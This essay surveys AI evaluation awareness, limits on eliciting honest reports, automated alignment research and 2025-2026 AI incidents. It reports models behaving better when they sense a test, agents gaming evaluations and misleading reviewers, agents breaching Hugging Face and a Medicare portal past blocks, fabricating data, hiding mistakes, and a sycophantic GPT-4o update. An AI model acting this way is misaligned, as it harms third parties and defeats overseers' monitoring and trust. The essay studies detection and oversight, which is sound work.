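There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes an experiment from an anti-scheming study by Apollo Research and OpenAI (September 2025). When the researchers removed thoughts about being in a test from a model's reasoning, its covert behavior increased. Some of the model's good conduct therefore depended on believing it was in a test, so its test results overstated how well it would behave elsewhere.

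Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that test awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Their post, which OpenAI also published, reports that OpenAI's o3 and newer models came to reason more about their own situation during training aimed at improving capabilities. Developers may therefore get models that recognize tests without training them to do so. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), concludes that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

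An artificial example shows how far behavior in two settings can diverge. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, gave a small language model identical multiple-choice questions under two labels, A and B. They first taught it a mixture of two policies:

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x),

where x is a question with its label, y is an answer, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The first policy answered A questions correctly and refused B questions. The second did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. This raised the weight of the first policy, and accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63. Accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were the same.

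If A stood for tests and B for real use, a developer who saw only A would think the training had succeeded. Retraining on newer data would not necessarily help. In a second experiment, tasks were labelled by year, and a model trained on 2025 tasks still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues built these failures into the model beforehand, so the experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

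Developers can make tests more like real use by starting from real conversations. In 2025, Williams and co-authors at OpenAI proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having another model write a new one. This avoids inventing a situation, but it covers only situations that have already come up, and someone still has to judge the new reply.

Developers with access to a model's internals can also check whether a good test result depends on the model recognizing that it is being tested. In several studies cited by Li and colleagues, safety-relevant behavior changed when researchers altered internal signals associated with test awareness. If a model passes a test but fails when developers suppress those signals, they have reason to distrust the pass.

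### Asking the model

Developers could ask an assistant that took someone's table how it did so, since it has a record. The models in *AuditBench* often admitted to their planted behaviors before Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. Afterward they confessed far less often but kept much of the behavior, which was still stronger than in the original Llama model.

Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have. These false admissions misled the investigating agent, so it did worse with that tool than with none. An admission is therefore a reason to investigate, but developers still need other evidence to confirm it.

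"Eliciting latent knowledge" is the problem of training a system to report what it believes, including about things its developers cannot check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a system that receives a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check an answer about temperature against the report, but they have no measurement of sunshine. The system may be able to infer sunshine from its effect on the reported measurements, but the developers' feedback cannot depend on it directly.

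An answer y about a variable Y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if the system considers y the most likely value:

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ,

where Pr_A stands for the system's own probabilities and o for what it observes. A system can be honest and wrong if it has poor information.

Training might instead produce an "evaluation simulator," which gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. Suppose the developers judge answers about sunshine by assuming that warm days are sunny and cool days are not, and this rule is right on all 1,000 training days. An honest system that infers the weather correctly and an evaluation simulator would both score 1,000. Later, both are asked about a warm day in a region where warm days are often overcast, and the other measurements point to cloud. The honest system answers "cloudy," but the developers, still using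 their rule, would mark that wrong and accept the simulator's answer of "sunny."

Friedl and colleagues prove that this risk is general. A training strategy may produce the simulator if it does not favor one system over another when both perform optimally in training, and if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions. So no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behavior can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

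The proof uses the same ambiguity that let CoinRun's agents learn to run to the right. Honest answers and simulated ones are both optimal in every training condition, so the reward cannot select for one over the other.

Mistakes in the feedback make the problem worse if the system can learn to predict them. If 30 of the 1,000 training days had been warm and overcast, the honest system would have scored 970 and the simulator 1,000. A second theorem shows that, under some technical conditions, every fully capable system trained on such feedback is the simulator. Random mistakes by the evaluator need not have this effect, because the simulator cannot predict them either.

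The first theorem gives no probability, so it is consistent with a strategy that produces an honest system 999 times in 1,000 and with one that never does. It also relies heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training algorithms find some solutions more easily than others, and the theorem does not determine whether honest reporting is easier to learn than predicting an evaluator. Nor does it rule out strategies that use a system's internal computation as well as its answers.

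Encouragingly, the same paper shows that if a system is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so developers who reward true answers also reward honesty. Rewarding only true answers is difficult when developers cannot check them. The paper also assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which may be untrue of a system that understands the weather in an unfamiliar way.

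Training can make models more candid about some things. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, worked on two relevant habits: saying something under pressure that the model knows to be false, and answering confidently instead of indicating what it does not know. In both cases, the leading training method improved the model's score on a test not used to develop the method.

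These gains show that a model can learn to admit ignorance and to stop telling some lies. They are weaker evidence that it would reveal a goal nobody suspects, because the researchers already knew which habits to measure. Researchers can also score admissions about a goal they planted, but when the goal is unknown they have nothing to check an admission against.

### Correcting a failure that researchers can measure

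Once researchers have named a failure and can measure it, AI agents can do much of the work of correcting it. Chen and colleagues tested this on ten failures, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small language model and shared the results. Each trial was allotted about 30 minutes on one processor.

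The agents tried to improve scores on three to five tests of the failure. For each test, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on every test. A method that achieved 50% of the possible improvement on one test and 8% on another would score √(0.5 × 0.08), or 20%. If a method made no improvement on one of the tests, its overall score was zero. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

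For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size, and reduced the failure in nearly all the staged conversations run with Petri. When the agents optimized for only one test, the improvement did not generalize. Even when a failure has already been identified, finding a correction that carries over to new situations therefore requires several different measurements.

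For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to work on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method was also picked from about 150 scored methods, so its score probably includes some luck.

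In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognize tests, because that could have improved its score without improving its behavior in deployment. The audit measured only these failures, so the similar scores don't mean the two models were equally safe overall.

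The agents sometimes cheated, and monitors that read their reasoning flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." In ten, the agent imitated the format of a test in the training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals; some attempts involved more than one of these. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from the flagged attempts. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluation.

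All of this depended on tests that gave a score within minutes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research on tasks whose results are hard to check could look convincing to both people and AI agents while containing systematic errors that neither notices. Developers would then believe they had aligned a system when they had not, even if the agents doing the research had no wish to sabotage it.

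Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures often have no test, which leaves their agents with nothing to optimize. One of their proposals is a program that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Somebody would first have to find those examples, perhaps in a system already in use.

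## How errors in deployed AI systems were found in 2025 and 2026

Most of the well-documented AI failures of 2025 and 2026 happened in developers' own tests and training runs, not in products. They are still good evidence about how errors are found, because many of the systems could act on the real internet and investigators later worked out when the systems took each action. The clearest product failure was also found the fastest.

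### Failures in products

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, on Thursday, April 24, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

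OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before releasing a model update that proved sycophantic. Automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and ratings and usage patterns from a small user trial suggested that people liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for model behavior discourage sycophancy, but its release process did not test for it. The company released the update, giving the users' ratings more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

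The ratings were a poor check because OpenAI had also used thumbs up and thumbs down as a reward when it trained the update. A model that learned to please users would do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The feedback channel failed at its third step, which is to judge the outcome by the right standard.

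After the model's release, user complaints provided another kind of evidence. They came from some of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, a figure given in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations, which it supplied. This user could recognize a bad answer because they were only pretending, but someone who really wanted that encouragement might have clicked thumbs up.

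Another product failure closely resembles Dragan's hypothetical assistant that took someone else's restaurant table. In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber agency, uses the case as an example of goal misalignment (ASD, 2026). The user got the class they had asked for, so they could have rated the result favorably. The customer who lost a place had the most reason to object, but nobody asks that customer to rate the assistant.

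### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were language models that could use software tools, and OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem back to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server. More notes followed, and the server became a message board. A longer technical report from OpenAI describes three occasions on which staff saw part of the problem before the intrusion:

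- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed unauthorized internet access.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop.
- On July 5, after heavy agent traffic had knocked out the server, another alert led staff to take it offline and repair it. The leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and testing resumed on July 7.

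The intrusion into Hugging Face began on July 11. Axios concludes in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. People had recorded traces of the error, so more alerts of the same kind might not have helped. They misjudged how serious the activity was, and communication failed between those who had seen different parts of it.

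Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits an anomaly-detection system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Safety filters on commercial models had blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an openly available model on its own computers. After the analysis, the company still did not know whose model had carried out the attack.

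OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, asking whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems prompted a separate investigation. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of them. The name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's records. Tracing the error to a model, the fourth step of the channel, required evidence from both companies. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI had been alerted.

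The test score would not have revealed the intrusion. Most of the agents had already found the answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read about the test online and believed that its scoring program also checked how they got the answer. OpenAI's version did not, so the cheating counted as success and the intrusion did not improve the agents' scores.

### A victim that did not notice

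The victim of an intrusion may not discover it. In the early hours of June 19, 2026, Australian time (June 18 in the United States), an OpenAI agent gained access to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent viewed non-public statistics and file names, but no individual patient's data.

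Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the system repeatedly blocked the OpenAI agent before the agent found a way in, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. Services Australia still learned of the intrusion from OpenAI.

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November 2026 show how long it took to report the Medicare breach and respond to it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, at the agency's public address for reporting security problems. The agency's security team saw the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the vulnerability on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening.

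The portal stayed online for 88 days after the intrusion. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to send the email, and the agency took five more to act. OpenAI attributed its delay in reporting to "validating and investigating the facts." If OpenAI had detected the intrusion immediately and the later steps had taken just as long, the portal would still have stayed online for more than a month.

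Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. According to bzh.life, Google's Gemini also entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May, which was confirmed in September. Anthropic's earliest breach appears to have come before Gemini's, although the site calls the Gemini case the first known of its kind. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, have also reported incidents months after they happened.

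Outsiders can sometimes see an error before the developer says anything about it. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a little-used German wiki and left messages for one another. Moderators were deleting the pages by June, and one agent responded by posting directions to a backup page. According to Fortune (2026), outside researchers connected the activity to OpenAI because about half the accounts had names referring to the company and the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down.

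The public learned about the wiki from the press in September. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already disclosed. If the researchers' inference is right, OpenAI got the feedback months before anyone else who might have learned from it.

### Wrong work that looks right

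On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected model behavior. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that all six cases arose in training or testing. Some involved errors that a user would have been unlikely to notice.

In one case, a model had to find earnings figures for a county in California. It used someone else's exposed access key without permission but still could not retrieve the figures. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, it then invented them and presented them as data from the requested source. An organization may find a record that its key was misused, but a user who gets a plausible number has no reason to complain unless they check the source, and they probably asked the model so they wouldn't have to.

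Another report concerned GPT-5.6 Sol, which writes a summary of its work during long tasks and continues from that summary. Some summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes from the user. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* describes an agent that could not find certain historical data and proposed to make up plausible values, admitting this only if the user asked. Another agent noticed that some sources did not match their labels and told its continuation not to mention the discrepancy. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the models often followed such instructions.

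These errors were found because the models had written down their intentions. OpenAI's monitoring detected instructions to hide mistakes or other misconduct in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol's training, compared with 0.27% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The drop probably reflects some real improvement, but the rate would also fall if the newer model hid mistakes just as often and wrote about it less. Checking a random sample of final answers against their sources would help distinguish these explanations.

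The table gives the time from the start of each problem to its discovery and disclosure. For the Anthropic and Gemini cases, the third date is when the incident became public.

| Case | Setting | Start | Developer aware | Affected party or public aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Product | April 24, 2025 | April 27 (3 days) | Users saw the answers directly |
| OpenAI agents' message board | Training and tests | May 12, 2026 | Late May (about 2 weeks) | August 5 (85 days) |
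| Invented earnings figures | Training or test | May 15, 2026 | May 25 (10 days) | September 16 (124 days) |
| Medicare portal | Test | June 19, 2026 | By August 12 (at most 54 days) | September 10 (83 days) |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Test | July 11, 2026 | July 20 (9 days) | By July 16 (at most 5 days) |
| Unrelated instructions in summaries | Training or test | July 18, 2026 | August 9 (22 days) | September 16 (60 days) |
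| Anthropic's three breaches | Tests | From April 2026 | By July 30 | July 30 (3 to 4 months) |
| Gemini | Test | May 2026 | By September | September (about 4 months) |

### Causes

Few of these cases have been shown to be goal misgeneralization, which requires correct training feedback. The GPT-4o update clearly does not qualify, because its training rewarded some of the behavior that OpenAI later regretted.

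Rewarded shortcuts also contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed hidden files and system settings during training, and that training had reinforced this when it helped them complete tasks. The test then gave them a strong reason to try it, because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join in.

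The unauthorized cooperation looks more like misgeneralization. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they carried this behavior over to situations where the tool was switched off. This would closely resemble the CoinRun agents' error, except that OpenAI also found that the models had improvised cooperation during training and that training had reinforced it, so some of the feedback was wrong.

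Other incidents began with faulty test environments, including Anthropic's misconfigured tests. In another of OpenAI's six reports, agents had to complete a spreadsheet together using local files, but a faulty setup kept them from opening one another's files, so they uploaded the spreadsheet to a public website. A faulty environment can explain how an agent could reach the internet, but not why it used that access as it did. Repairing the environment removes one opportunity, but the agent may still tend to look for others.

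The least explained case involved an unreleased model that put unrelated instructions into its own summaries, including one to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries, called the behavior extremely rare and saw no obvious way it increased the model's reward. These findings don't rule out an unintended goal, but the behavior could also be a quirk of text generation that serves no goal. To establish that the model has such a goal, researchers would have to show that the goal predicts what the model does in new situations, as Langosco and colleagues did by letting their CoinRun agent pass through the wall.

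### Changes in monitoring

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release. It also committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions, even when user ratings look good. This addresses the specific mistake it made, but it depends on testers noticing the next problem and managers believing them.

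OpenAI's main change after the Hugging Face intrusion was to expand chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another model reads an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not the tests that led to the intrusion. It now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing, and whenever Astra-class models use tools for any purpose.

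OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning finding. For the most severe alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule would have mattered on June 27, when an alert reached the right people but they let the test continue. Hugging Face also changed its alerts after the intruders spread through its systems over a weekend, so that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

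According to OpenAI's retrospective tests, the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, giving the models the instructions and software used in its products reduced their tendency to compromise outside systems during the hacking test by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also reports that another model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

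These results are encouraging, but OpenAI measured them itself, on an incident it had already studied. It had also used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at recognizing this type of behavior, so they should do well on that incident. A fairer test would use failures the monitors' builders had not seen, and would also count false alarms among ordinary runs.

The agents' openness also made monitoring easier. They sometimes tried to deceive the test's automated scoring programs, but they discussed these attempts in their reasoning, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to mislead human reviewers. None of the attempts it observed altered the records its monitors read. A system that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch this way.

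### Errors missing from the record

One can read these cases as good news about feedback, because users, moderators, a victim's security system and later reviews all supplied signals that the original tests had missed. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in its own records even though nobody had complained, so detailed logs can help developers find and correct errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

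Less reassuringly, errors often went undiscovered for weeks or months, even when the AI systems' actions left records on other people's computers. The known cases also include only the errors somebody found, so they may misrepresent how common each kind of error is. Suppose AI systems caused 100 intrusions and invented figures in 1,000 reports, and people discovered 80% of the intrusions but only 5% of the reports with invented figures. The public record would contain 80 intrusions and 50 such reports. Intrusions would make up 62% of known errors but only 9% of all errors.

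The known delays between an error and its discovery probably understate the true average, because errors that take longer to surface may not have been found yet. If half of all errors surface after one month and the other half after 12, a survey of errors made six months ago will find only the first half and put the average delay at one month, when the true average is six and a half months. The incidents of 2026 are recent enough for this to matter.

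Incomplete disclosure further limits what outsiders know about these errors. OpenAI said that its six reports were not comprehensive and did not indicate how often such behavior occurs. The reports omitted the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI had recorded more than a month earlier. Global News reports that the company has acknowledged some incidents only after other people made them public. According to Fortune (2026), the outside review of the Hugging Face intrusion by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research covered only July 7 to 13, so it did not include the warnings in May and June. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told SBS News (*'Literally terrifying'*) that outsiders depend on OpenAI's goodwill to learn what is happening.

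OpenAI's new disclosure rules should weaken this filter somewhat. They cover unauthorized actions and attempts to evade oversight, even if they caused no harm. OpenAI can also publish a report before it has found the cause or a fix. The reported deadlines for publishing start only once somebody has found the error. Information Age quotes an Australian official's email citing news reports that OpenAI would publish cases within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation.

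Developers could estimate how many errors they are missing by having two teams review the same records separately. Suppose one team finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the errors the first team found, so if the teams' chances of finding an error are independent, its 30 should be about half of the total. That suggests about 60 errors, including 10 that neither team found. But if both teams overlook invented figures because neither checks the original sources, the estimate will leave out those errors too.
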